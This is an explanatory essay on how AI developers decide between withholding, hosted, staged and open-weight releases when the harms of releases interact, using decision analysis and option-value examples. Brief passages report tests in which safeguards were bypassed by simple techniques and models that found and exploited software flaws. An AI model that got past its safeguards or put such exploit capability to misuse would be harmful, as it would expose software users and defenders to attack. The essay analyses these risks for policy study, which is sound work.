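# Deciding how to release AI models when the effects of a release interact

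## What a release changes and why its effects may not add up

A developer releases an AI model when it lets people outside the organisation use, study or modify the model. The model is a very large file of numbers, known as weights or parameters, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run it. The developer's release policy determines who gets access, in what form, when, and with which safeguards (measures against misuse, such as training the model to refuse certain requests).

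Releasing an AI model does both good and harm. Often one can't judge a release by valuing each effect separately and adding up the values, because the value of one effect depends on the others. This happens because what a release does depends on what rival developers have released, how fast defenders repair weaknesses, and what anyone can still change afterwards.

### From withholding to open weights

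*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places release options on a six-level scale, from systems that only the developer can access to systems that anyone can download with their training data and code. Five categories are enough for decisions about risk, and they differ most in how much of a release the developer can undo.

Under full withholding, nobody outside the developer uses the model. OpenAI chose this for GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. A developer can end this policy at any time, but the people who went without the model do not get the lost time back. Withholding also depends on keeping the model's weights secure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international expert review, warns that stolen weights would pose much the same risks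 as published ones. It states that no publicly confirmed theft was known as of December 2025.

Hosted access keeps the weights on the developer's servers, and users send requests through an application or an API (an interface that other software can call). *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that the developer can monitor this traffic and block a user at any time. The developer can also cut off all users at once. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic had to disable both models for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The government lifted the order within three weeks, and access was to return from 1 July, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy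 its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). A developer can therefore withdraw hosted access and later restore it, but it can't undo what users did with the model while they had access.

Selected access usually means hosted access for approved users only. A developer can also give approved users the weights, but Solaiman thought this unreliable because recipients can pass the file on. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI at first limited GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small number of approved customers. Anthropic sorts security professionals into three tiers with progressively fewer restrictions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) describes a company test in which Claude Opus 5.5 tried ten multi-stage cyber operations five times each. The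 results depended heavily on the level of access. For users outside the programme, the safeguards stopped every task at the first prompt. In the defence tier, they stopped 46 of the 50 attempts. In the tier for authorised attack testing, they stopped none, and the model completed 34.

Staged release widens access in steps, so the developer can stop between them. Its purpose, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), is to let developers watch for unexpected uses and adjust safeguards before the model is fully open. OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, this way in 2019, publishing four sizes over nine months. Google took a similar approach in September 2026, when it withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the general public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). It first gave the model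 to vetted cyber defenders and planned to use their feedback before widening access, according to BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*. A defender-first window is the time defenders have with a model before the public gets it. A developer can halt a staged release only while the weights remain private. In 2022, Stability AI began by hosting its image generator Stable Diffusion, but someone leaked the weights twelve days later.

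Open weights are weights that anyone can download. Websites that distribute them can delete their copies, which stops many casual users but does not remove the copies people already hold. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. The framework, written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, gives Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 as an example of a carefully staged release. Vetted security partners tested the model first, wider access and an API followed, and the weights came last. Z.AI could still have stopped at any point before it released the weights.

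Anyone who downloads a model still needs the hardware to run it. Solaiman and colleagues estimated that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, needed at least $200,000 worth of processors to run locally. That limits who can use the biggest open models directly, but it offers less protection than it seems to, because one well-equipped team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered version for everyone else.

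### What the developer leaves to others

Tse and colleagues trace a model's risk to what it can do, the setting in which people run it, who might misuse it, and how well society withstands harm. A developer directly shapes the model's abilities. It has some influence over the setting and the users while it hosts the model, but almost no influence over society's resilience.

Other people decide the rest. Attackers decide how hard to try to get around the safeguards, and rivals decide when to release something comparable. A regulator can overrule the developer, as happened with the June order. Defenders decide what to do with the flaws a model finds. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI sent 304 critical findings from GPT-6 Cyber to the Linux maintainers, along with proposed patches. A patch protects users only after the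 maintainers accept it and the users install it.

### Baseline, marginal risk and interaction

The world changes with or without a given release, so estimating the release's effect requires comparing it with what would happen otherwise. Marginal risk is the risk with the release minus the risk without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a procedure for assessing it. The assessor names the threat, establishes how much of it already exists and what defences there are, and only then considers what the model adds and how easily defenders could respond. By this test, an open model that repeats facts about pathogens already on the internet adds little risk, while open image models that users can tune to produce sexual images of a particular person add a good deal. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure does not weigh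 the benefits of a release or what would be lost by forgoing it.

The answer also depends on the baseline, and developers do not agree on one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists several in use, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model and competitors' models.

Effects are separable if one can assess them one at a time and add the results, because none depends on the others. Where they are not separable, the interaction is the gap between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects. Take two comparable models, A and B, and measure all harm from a baseline in which neither is out. Write H(A) for the harm if only A comes out, H(B) for the harm if only B does, and H(A,B) for the harm if both do. Then

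interaction = H(A,B) − H(A) − H(B)

and, if A is already out, releasing B adds

H(A,B) − H(A) = H(B) + interaction.

In the following table the numbers are invented and the units arbitrary. Either model alone causes harm of 40.

| Case | A alone | B alone | Both | Interaction | Harm the second release adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping | 40 | 40 | 40 | −40 | 0 |
| Additive | 40 | 40 | 80 | 0 | 40 |
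| Compounding | 40 | 40 | 90 | +10 | 50 |

The harms from releasing two models, A and B, overlap when the models are substitutes, meaning that they give the same people access to the same capability. In that case, anyone who would misuse B is already misusing A. The harms add when the models do damage in unconnected areas, and they compound when having both models lets someone do what neither would allow alone.

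Suppose releasing B would bring benefits worth 25 and the harms overlap. B's developer should hold back while A is unreleased, because B would add 40 in harm, and release B once A is out, because it would add none. If the benefits are instead worth 45 and the harms compound, the developer should release B if A is not out, because B would add 40, and hold back if A is out, because B would add 50. The additive row is the only one where B adds 40 whatever A's developer does, so B's developer can decide without considering A, although a regulator who cares about total harm still faces 80 if both are released.

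This example treats B's benefits as fixed, but if A already serves most of the people B would help, B's benefits overlap with A's too. A developer that subtracts the overlap from B's harm but not from its benefits overstates the value of its own release.

Interaction also complicates blame, because the harm each model adds given the other's release sums to the total harm only when the releases don't interact. In the overlapping row, each developer can truthfully say that its model added nothing given the other's release, although together the two models caused a harm of 40. In the compounding row, each developer can be blamed for 50, which sums to 100, although the actual harm is 90.

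### Where separability fails

The table shows that the harm of one release depends on other releases, which is the plainest way effects fail to add up. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders. Five months later, similar abilities to build complete cyberattacks were available in Z.AI's open model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a report for Anthropic by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026). By then, Anthropic could presumably prevent less harm by restricting its own model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open model from August 2025, seems to have overlapped with other open models from the start. It came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge relevant to weapons, but open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot performed comparably, according to *Toward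 a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

There is also some evidence that the effects of releases compound. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) found in experiments that combining models enables misuse even when each model is safe by itself. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the same point about weapons, saying that a model with specialist knowledge becomes considerably more dangerous if it can work with a second model that is good at planning. A developer will miss this added risk if it tests its model only in isolation.

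Separability also fails within a single release, because defenders and attackers use the same access to look for the same flaws. An attacker gains nothing from a flaw that a defender has repaired, and a defender gains less from finding a flaw that an attacker has already exploited. The benefit and the harm therefore both depend on who gets to each flaw first, so one cannot estimate them separately and subtract. With GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's researchers found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, which Mozilla has begun to fix, and also developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel.

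That is the argument for giving defenders access first. Anthropic's partners used their early access to Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, though that count alone is little evidence of how many were still unfixed when GLM-5.3 was released. Open weights also let defenders adapt a model and run it on their own machines. Tse and colleagues accept that this lowers the overall risk only if defences improve faster than attackers gain capability.

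A release decision also affects which options remain later. A developer that could publish its weights now, or host the model for six months and then decide, cannot value the two dates separately, because publishing now removes the later decision. When Fasano and colleagues reported in September 2026 that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, Z.AI had already published the weights and could not withdraw them. (Anthropic competes with Z.AI, but the point about timing doesn't depend on the figures.) Quasi-option value is the extra value of keeping a choice open because one expects to learn something before making it. Waiting can also close options, because a defender-first window is available only until attackers get a comparable model elsewhere.

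Finally, how bad one more harm is depends on how much harm there is already. Kapoor and colleagues warned, for example, that AI-generated child sexual abuse material may overwhelm the police resources that deal with it. After that, each new case does more damage than the last because nobody is free to investigate it. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) finds the same idea in definitions of systemic risk from finance and nuclear safety, where the failure of an institution can be worse than the sum of the individual harms that led to it. Tse and colleagues take this to mean that the same model can be acceptable in one society and unacceptable in another, depending on how much harm each can absorb at the time.

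This can happen even when the number of incidents is additive. Suppose A and B each lead to 40 break-ins, 80 in all, and responders can handle 60. If a break-in does 1 unit of harm with a response and 1.5 without one, the total is 60 + 30 = 90, which is the compounding row of the table. The harm compounds here even though no attacker has combined the two models. The model released second appears to have done 50 units of harm and the first 40, although the models are identical.

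## Methods of decision analysis for effects that interact

Allowing for every possible interaction would require an analyst to model most of the world, even for a single release. Decision analysis, a set of methods for choosing under uncertainty, includes conditions under which the analyst can safely leave factors out of the model. The methods use a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. The best option has the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

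### When unaffected outcomes cancel

Let x be an outcome that a release changes, such as losses from cyberattacks, and let y be one that it leaves alone, such as losses from floods. Suppose total value is a sum, u(x) + v(y). If releasing leads to x₁ and withholding leads to x₀, the difference in value is

[u(x₁) + v(y)] − [u(x₀) + v(y)] = u(x₁) − u(x₀).

The term v(y) cancels, so the analyst can compare the options without knowing how bad the floods will be. This also holds under uncertainty, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. It holds even if floods and cyberattacks tend to occur in the same years, provided the release doesn't change the probability of floods.

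Now suppose that total value is u(x) + v(y) + k·u(x)·v(y), where k is a constant. The same subtraction gives

[u(x₁) − u(x₀)] · [1 + k·v(y)].

The floods now scale the effect of the release. Suppose the release makes cyberattack losses worse by 10 and also brings a benefit of 12, which floods do not scale. In a year without floods, v(y) is 0, the multiplier is 1, and the release is worthwhile. If k is −0.1 and floods are bad enough that v(y) is −5, the multiplier is 1.5. The release then makes cyberattack losses worse by 15, which is more than the benefit of 12. The benefit needed to break even has risen from 10 to 15, although the release does not affect the floods.

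Without that separate benefit, the floods would not affect the choice. The multiplier would scale every option's effect on x by the same amount, and the ranking would stay the same as long as the multiplier was positive. So under this formula y matters when the decision maker has to weigh x against something that y does not scale. (It can also matter if x and y are both uncertain and tend to move together.)

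Keeney (1971), in *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions*, derived the formula and showed how to find k. Set the utility of a reference outcome (x₀, y₀) to zero. Then

k = [u(x₁,y₁) − u(x₁,y₀) − u(x₀,y₁)] / [u(x₁,y₀) · u(x₀,y₁)].

The same algebra works for harms. For the two models whose harms compounded, at 40 each and 90 together, the interaction is 90 − 40 − 40 = 10. This is the numerator of k, and the denominator is the product of the separate harms, 40 × 40 = 1,600, so k is 0.00625. The multiplier on the second release is 1 + 0.00625 × 40 = 1.25, which raises its harm from 40 to 50.

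### The sure-thing principle

An older argument for ignoring what two options have in common comes from Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*. He describes a businessman who is considering buying a property and believes its value depends on the next presidential election. The businessman decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he buys without waiting to find out. Savage called this the sure-thing principle. In his formal version, if two acts have the same consequences whenever some event B does not occur, the preference between them must not depend on what those shared consequences are.

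The sure-thing principle looks like the cancellation of v(y), but it applies to events that exclude each other. The Republican and the Democrat can't both win, so what the businessman would get under one can't change the value of what he would get under the other. Floods and cyberattacks, however, can happen in the same year and draw on the same emergency budget. Someone can therefore fully accept the sure-thing principle and still deny that the two losses add. Concluding that floods are irrelevant because the release won't affect them requires a further assumption about values.

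The principle can also mislead when the choice changes how likely the event is. Pearl (2016), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, reassessed it in the light of modern work on causation, and releases show why causation matters here. Suppose a developer values the outcomes as follows:

| | Rival holds back | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Developer releases | 10 | 2 |
| Developer holds back | 8 | 0 |

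Releasing is better by 2 in either column. But suppose the developer's release would raise the chance of the rival releasing from 20% to 80%. Then the expected value of releasing is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6, and that of holding back is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4, so comparing column by column gives the wrong answer. The analyst can fix this by choosing events that the developer doesn't influence, such as "the rival would release only if the developer did". In that case, releasing yields 2 and holding back yields 8, so releasing is no longer better in every case.

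### Putting the conditions to a decision maker

Whether values add depends on somebody's preferences, and an analyst can test it. Panchal's Purdue University lecture notes, *Multi-attribute Utility Theory*, present tests from Keeney and Raiffa's textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*.

Utility independence is the weaker condition. An outcome x is utility independent of y if the decision maker's preferences between gambles on x, with y held fixed, are the same at every level of y. To test this, an analyst could ask a regulator to imagine a year with few floods and say what guaranteed number of serious break-ins would be as bad as a coin flip between 0 and 100. A cautious regulator might say 60. The analyst then asks the same question for a year of severe floods. If the answer is still 60, and other gambles give equally stable answers, break-ins pass the test.

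If the answer rises to 75, they fail the test, and a policy that guaranteed 70 break-ins would be worse than the coin flip in the dry year but better in the wet one. The analyst also has to run the test in the other direction, because x can be utility independent of y without y being utility independent of x. When each is utility independent of the other, Keeney's formula applies, with a single k.

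Additive independence is stricter, and it is what the simple sum requires. Here the analyst offers two coin flips:

- heads brings both a severe flood and a severe wave of cyberattacks, and tails brings neither;
- heads brings only the flood, and tails brings only the attacks.

Each disaster has a 50% chance in both flips, and only the pairing differs. A regulator who is indifferent between the flips at every level of severity has additive preferences, and k is zero. One who prefers the second flip thinks two disasters together are worse than the sum of each alone. With good things in place of disasters, the same test identifies complements, which are worth more together, and substitutes, which are worth less together.

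### Interaction in the facts and in the valuation

These tests concern only values, because the coin flips stipulate what happens. The answers are not evidence of what a release would cause. Effects can also interact causally, as when the number of attacks that succeed depends jointly on a model's abilities and patching speed. Security experts should assess that interaction, while whoever is responsible for the decision should judge how much worse the hundredth loss is than the first.

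Even when outcomes arise separately, their values can interact in several ways. One is convex damage, where each further incident does more damage than the last, for example when break-ins outnumber responders. If damage is one hundredth of the square of the number of incidents, ten extra incidents add 5 units of damage when there are already 20 incidents, and 17 units when there are already 80.

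When there is a threshold, even the uncertainty about y matters. Suppose a government fund can cover losses of 100 a year, and a release would add losses of 30. If floods are certain to cost 50, the fund covers everything. If floods are equally likely to cost 0 or 100, their average cost is the same, but half the time the total is 130 and 30 goes unpaid. Without the release, the fund would cover all losses in either case. The floods therefore affect the cost of the release, even though the release doesn't cause them and has no statistical connection to them. A risk of this kind is called a background risk.

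Keeney thought it often reasonable to assume that attitudes to risk in one outcome don't depend on the others, but he had in mind a case where the others are fixed. When a model is released, they rarely are. However, if the utility of total losses follows an exponential curve, an independent background risk multiplies every option's expected utility by the same factor, so the ranking of the options doesn't change. An analyst who chooses that curve because it makes calculation easier is therefore also assuming that background risk doesn't matter.

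The line between facts and values depends on how fully the analyst describes the outcomes. Savage gives the example of someone who can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket before a picnic, whose preference seems to depend on whether the picnic will be near water. Savage replies that the consequence is the resulting experience, such as a refreshing swim or sitting on a shadeless beach with a racket while one's friends swim, rather than ownership of the racket. Describing an outcome as "a hundred break-ins" is incomplete in the same way, because it omits whether anyone was free to respond. An analyst can include the shortage of responders in the forecast of losses or in the value of each break-in, but including it in both counts it twice.

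### Drawing a release decision

An influence diagram shows what affects what. Howard and Matheson (1984), in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, draw decisions as boxes and uncertain quantities as circles. An arrow into a circle means that the probabilities for that quantity depend on what the arrow comes from. An arrow into a box means that the decision maker will know what the arrow comes from before choosing. Later diagrams add value nodes for what the decision maker wants to maximise.

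The usual way to build one is to start from value and work backwards. The analyst asks the developer what it would most like to know in order to predict the costs and benefits, then what it would need to know to predict that, and so on. For a choice between hosted access and open weights, a simple result might be:

| Node | Depends on | Feeds into |
|---|---|---|
| Form of release (decision) | – | attack losses, use, press coverage |
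| Rival's model | – | attack losses |
| Patching speed | – | attack losses |
| Attack losses | release, rival's model, patching | cost of attacks (value) |
| Use | release | benefit to users (value) |
| Press coverage | release | nothing |
| Flood losses | – | cost of floods (value) |

The total is the sum of the three value nodes. The analyst can now prune.

The first node to remove is press coverage, which the release affects but which affects nothing the developer values. *Intelligent Probabilistic Inference* (2013) proves that removing such a "barren" node leaves the answer unchanged. Whether a node is barren depends on the question, so press coverage has to be put back if the developer cares about its reputation.

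Next, the analyst looks for value nodes that can't be reached from the decision by following the arrows. Shachter (2013) explains in *Bayes-Ball* that a decision affects only the value nodes downstream of it. The cost of floods isn't downstream of the release, so the analyst can drop it. The flood losses node then has no outgoing arrows, so the analyst can drop it too. Removing these nodes from the diagram is equivalent to the earlier cancellation of v(y).

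The analysis has to keep the rival's model and the patching speed. The developer controls neither, but both affect attack losses, as does the release.

Suppose the government pays for floods and cyberattacks out of one limited fund. The analyst must then replace the two separate costs with a single value node, unpaid claims, which depends on flood losses and attack losses together. That node is downstream of the release, so flood losses return to the diagram even though nobody has gained any control over floods. A factor matters to the choice if it shares a value node with something the decision changes, unless the analyst can show that it only rescales every option in the same way.

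Some factors affect a forecast without affecting which option is best. With separate funds, a developer can ignore floods when choosing how to release a model, but a finance ministry has to include them when predicting next year's total losses.

Shachter's algorithm does this pruning in time proportional to the size of the diagram, and an analyst can run it before estimating any probabilities. It keeps every arrow that might matter, however small the effect. Missing arrows deserve more suspicion because, as Howard and Matheson stress, leaving one out asserts that there is no influence. The table has no arrow from the release to the rival's model, which amounts to assuming that the rival will not respond. This was the mistake in the sure-thing example.

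### Choices that have to be made together

So far the developer has had one choice to make. A release policy combines several choices, and the best option for each can depend on the others.

Suppose a developer offers a model to approved users only, with light safeguards, and is considering two changes. Opening access to everyone would bring benefits of 30 and misuse costing 50. Stronger safeguards would cost 10 to run. They would prevent nothing among the approved users, who don't misuse the model. With open access, however, they would cut misuse from 50 to 5, while blocking some legitimate requests and so reducing the benefits from 30 to 25. Relative to the present policy, the values are:

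| | Light safeguards | Strong safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Approved users only | 0 | −10 |
| Everyone | 30 − 50 = −20 | 25 − 5 − 10 = +10 |

Changing either access or safeguards alone makes things worse, but changing both makes things better. If a separate team decides on each, and each takes the other's current policy as given, both will correctly reject their own change and the company will stay at zero. Adding the separate effects would be even more misleading, since it gives −30 for a package worth +10. The difference of 40 is the interaction between the two changes.

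A developer can't work out whether it needs a defender-first window until it knows what safeguards it will have. Suppose the window would reduce benefits by 4 through delay and, by letting defenders patch, cut any remaining misuse by 40%. If access opens with light safeguards, the window reduces misuse from 50 to 30, for a net gain of 16. If access opens with strong safeguards, it reduces misuse only from 5 to 3, for a net loss of 2. The window and the safeguards both complement wider access, but they are substitutes for each other.

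Businesses face the same problem with ordinary products. In a paper that Howard and Matheson reprint, Daniel Owen considers a company deciding how much production capacity to add and what price to charge. He concludes that it must find the best price for each possible capacity. Similarly, a developer planning a release would compare whole packages, each with its best combination of settings. Anthropic's tiers for security professionals are such a package, because they tie looser safeguards to stricter control over who gets access.

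### What two pieces of information are worth

A developer can also pay for more information before choosing, such as tests of the model or a survey of how fast defenders patch vulnerabilities. Information has value only if it could change the choice. Its value is the expected utility of deciding with it minus the expected utility of deciding without it. The value of two pieces of information together can also differ from the sum of their separate values.

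Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, illustrate this with a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella. A barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes, because each is worth less once the commuter has the other. Temperature and dew point are complements. Neither alone helps much in predicting rain, but rain is likely when the two are close.

Resolving two uncertainties together can be worth more than the sum of resolving each alone, even when they are independent. In a 1966 paper that Howard and Matheson reprint, Howard analysed a company bidding for a contract without knowing its own costs or its rivals' lowest bid. On a scale where costs run from 0 to 1, learning its costs would be worth 1/96 to the company and learning the rival bid 27/96. Learning both would be worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum, because the company could then win every profitable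 contract and avoid taking any at a loss.

Howard and Matheson give an example in which the direction depends on how good the information is. A regulator must permit, restrict or ban a chemical without knowing how carcinogenic it is or how much people are exposed to it. Restricting it is best given current knowledge, with an expected cost of $2.2 million.

| Information ($ million) | Carcinogenicity alone | Exposure alone | Both |
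|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | 1.10 | 0.40 | 1.38 |
| Imperfect tests | 0.24 | 0 | 0.46 |

With perfect knowledge, the two facts are partial substitutes, because they are worth $1.38 million together, less than the $1.5 million sum of their separate values. With imperfect tests, they are complements. The exposure test is worthless alone because the regulator would restrict the chemical whatever the result, but it adds $0.22 million once the regulator has the carcinogenicity test.

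The stakes can also reverse the relationship. Suppose a release is worth 10, except when the model is dangerous and defenders patch slowly, in which case it loses 6. Each condition has an independent 50% chance. Without further information, the release has an expected value of 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 6 = 6. If a test shows that the model is dangerous, the expected value falls to 2, which is still positive, so the developer releases anyway and the test is worth nothing. A survey of patching speed alone is worth nothing for the same reason. With both results, the developer can avoid the one losing case, which raises the expected value by 1.5.

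If the loss is 26 instead, the expected value without information falls to 1. Either result alone is worth 4, because a bad result is now enough to stop the release, and both together are worth 6.5, less than the sum of 8. The two results have gone from complements to substitutes, although the tests and the odds are the same. This fits a finding of Chen and Waggoner, who asked whether any non-trivial pieces of information are substitutes in every decision and got a largely negative answer. An evaluation therefore has no fixed value. In the case with the smaller loss, a developer that judged each evaluation alone would cancel both evaluations.

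### The cost of joint judgements

Choosing which evaluations to run on a limited budget is much easier when the evaluations are substitutes than when they are complements. Chen and Waggoner show that fast algorithms can guarantee about 63% of the best achievable value for substitutes. For complements, no algorithm can guarantee any fraction of that value without checking an exponentially growing number of combinations.

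Eliciting values has the same difficulty. Suppose a release affects ten outcomes, each with five possible levels. If none of the outcomes can be valued independently of the others, the analyst must value 5¹⁰ combinations, nearly ten million. Keeney proved that under mutual utility independence, the analyst needs only one curve for each outcome, plus the utility of every combination in which each outcome is at either a high or a low level. For ten outcomes, that is still 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. Additive values need only the ten curves and ten weights, which helps explain why analysts use them.

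Defenders of the additive method can reply that most interactions won't change the decision and analysts can check which ones would. The MIT course notes *Multiattribute Utility Theory* acknowledge that the additive form rules out interaction, but recommend it as a possible first approximation for complex problems. Keeney's companion paper, *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences*, similarly argues for using utility independence as an approximation where it does not strictly hold.

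The check often takes little work. In the example of access and safeguards, the separate effects sum to −30, so the package is worthwhile if the interaction exceeds 30. The analyst can ask the engineers whether the benefit of strong safeguards would be more than 30 higher with open access than with approved users, without having to establish that the difference is 40. If a simple sum favours one option by more than any plausible interaction, the analyst doesn't need to estimate the interaction.

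This reply seems correct but incomplete, because the check is easy to do badly. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs. Suppose the simple sum favours a release by 12 and each pair interacts by −1. An analyst who tests the pairs one at a time, as if the interactions were themselves separable, will dismiss all of them, although together they lower the total to −33 and reverse the decision. Testing groups of outcomes that share a cause, such as all those that get worse when responders are overstretched, catches more of these combined effects with little extra work.

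People cannot test an interaction that nobody has thought of. Savage accepted that people can apply his decision theory only by considering an artificially small world. He could give no precise rule for choosing that world, and left the choice to judgement and experience. For a developer, that judgement includes deciding whether to treat its rival's next release as fixed.

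## The value of waiting when a release cannot be undone

A developer that hosts a model first can decide later, with better information, whether to publish its weights. A comparison of the expected benefits and harms of publishing can therefore mislead if it treats the choice as now or never. Economists studying the development of wild land worked out how to correct this mistake in the 1970s. Their reasoning also applies to AI models, but the result depends on where new information comes from and what rivals do in the meantime.

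### An all-or-nothing choice

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher considered a planner who can develop a natural area now or later. Development is permanent, and nobody yet knows how valuable the area will be if it is preserved. If the planner must develop all of the area or none of it, the prospect of learning more before the next decision can strengthen the case for preserving it now, and can never weaken it. Economists call this the irreversibility effect, and it holds even if the planner is not averse to risk. Henry published the same basic result in the same year.

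Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proves that if preserving is the better choice with poor information, it is still the better choice with good information. Developing now also settles the second period, so its expected value stays the same however much the planner later learns. Preserving now lets the planner choose later between developing and preserving, and a better-informed planner makes that choice at least as well as a worse-informed one, so better information never lowers the value of preserving.

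Quasi-option value measures how much an analyst underrates preservation by ignoring the chance to learn. Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, write it as

quasi-option value = (value of preserving now, with learning) − (value of preserving now, without learning).

In *Information and the concept of option value* (1989), Hanemann showed that quasi-option value is distinct from the value of information, though some economists had treated them as the same. Quasi-option value is what the information is worth to someone who has decided to preserve the area for now. The information is worth nothing to someone who has already developed the area, because they can't use it.

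### A two-period example

Suppose open weights would bring benefits of 10 in each of two periods, and hosted access benefits of 4. There is a 25% chance that the world is in a bad state, in which attackers can do serious damage with the weights. In that state, open weights cause harm of 40 in the second period, whichever period the developer published them in. Hosted access causes no harm. If the developer will learn nothing before the second period, its plans are worth:

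| Plan | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 10 + 10 − 0.25 × 40 | 10 |
| Host in both periods | 4 + 4 | 8 |
| Host, then publish | 4 + 10 − 0.25 × 40 | 4 |

The developer should publish now. But suppose it will learn the state before the second period. It can then host first, publish if the state is good and carry on hosting if it is bad, which is worth

4 + 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 12.5.

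Publishing now is still worth 10, less than the 12.5 from waiting, so the developer should wait. The quasi-option value is 12.5 − 8 = 4.5, which is the amount an analyst who ignored learning would have to add to the value of hosting to compare the options correctly. The information itself is worth only 2.5 to a developer that has not yet chosen, because learning raises the value of its best plan from 10 to 12.5. Attanasi and Montesano call this the waiting value and show that the quasi-option value is never smaller.

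A positive quasi-option value doesn't always justify waiting. Waiting reduces first-period earnings by 6, because hosting earns 4 instead of 10. In the bad state, it then leaves the developer 34 better off, because the developer avoids harm of 40 but again earns 6 less by hosting. Waiting to learn is therefore better than publishing now only if the chance of the bad state is above 6/34, or about 18%. At 10%, for example, the quasi-option value is 3.4, but publishing now is worth 16 and waiting only 13.4. Above 30%, the developer should host even without any prospect of learning, so that prospect changes the decision only when the chance is between about 18% and 30%.

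The value of waiting also depends on how likely the developer is to learn the state in time. If that probability is q, hosting first is worth 8 + 4.5q, which exceeds 10 only when q is above 44%. A developer that delays its release for six months without a plan to find out whether the model is dangerous may just lose six months of benefits.

### When a rival may release first

Now suppose a rival publishes a comparable model before the second period with probability r, whatever the state. The developer counts only the harm that its own release adds. In the bad state, that harm is 40 if the rival does not release. If the rival does release, the added harm is 0 if the two models' harms overlap, 40 if they add and 50 if they compound, as in the earlier example of models A and B. The benefits are the same as before.

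Waiting still costs 6 in the first period. If the rival holds back, waiting brings an expected saving of 0.25 × 34 = 8.5, for a net gain of 2.5. If the rival releases, the result depends on how the harms interact:

| Harms | Net gain from waiting if the rival releases | Expected net gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0 − 6 = −6 | 2.5(1 − r) − 6r = 2.5 − 8.5r |
| Add | 0.25 × (40 − 6) − 6 = 2.5 | 2.5 |
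| Compound | 0.25 × (50 − 6) − 6 = 5 | 2.5(1 − r) + 5r = 2.5 + 2.5r |

With overlapping harms, the advantage of waiting disappears once r reaches about 0.29. After the rival's release, the developer would publish in either state, so learning the state would not change its decision. With additive harms, the rival does not affect the value of waiting. With compounding harms, the rival makes waiting more valuable, because the developer's own release could then do more damage. The release is equally permanent in all three cases, but how much the developer should give up to avoid a permanent mistake depends on how much the mistake would add to the harm already under way.

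The formulas assume that the rival's decision doesn't depend on the state. If it does, r should be the chance that the rival releases when the state is bad. If the rival tests its model and holds back whenever the state is bad, the advantage of waiting stays at 2.5, even if the rival always releases when the state is good. So when harms overlap, "someone else will" is a reason to publish now only if there is evidence that the rival would publish a dangerous model, and not just a record of it publishing harmless ones.

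### When the first choice also changes later payoffs

Few release policies are all or nothing. A developer can publish a smaller model, open some tools and withhold others, or hire more or fewer people to monitor hosted use. Epstein asked how the prospect of better information affects a first choice, x₁, that can take many values.

In Epstein's model, the decision maker picks x₁, receives a signal, revises the probabilities of the possible states and then picks x₂ from whatever options x₁ has left. Let J(x₁, p) be the best expected payoff from that point, given revised probabilities p. The theorem concerns the slope of J with respect to x₁, meaning how much a little more x₁ would add to that payoff. Epstein evaluates this slope at the best x₁ under the more informative signal:

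- if the slope is a convex function of p, the more informative signal leads to the same x₁ or a higher one;
- if it is concave, the more informative signal leads to the same x₁ or a lower one;
- if it is neither, the effect can go either way, depending on which signals one compares.

This is because a better signal spreads out the revised probabilities. If the initial chance is 25%, a useless signal leaves it there, while a perfect one moves it to 100% a quarter of the time and to 0% otherwise, so the average is still 25%. The value of a little more x₁ is a convex function of the revised probability, so spreading out the probabilities raises that value on average.

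In one of Epstein's examples, a planner decides how much farmland to leave unpaved, and this choice matters later only because it limits how much farmland the planner can keep then. An extra acre left now is worth nothing later if the planner ends up paving it anyway, and worth something if the planner turns out to want it. A plot of that value against the planner's beliefs is flat at zero and then rises in a straight line, so it is convex. Better information therefore leads the planner to leave more farmland, as the irreversibility effect predicts.

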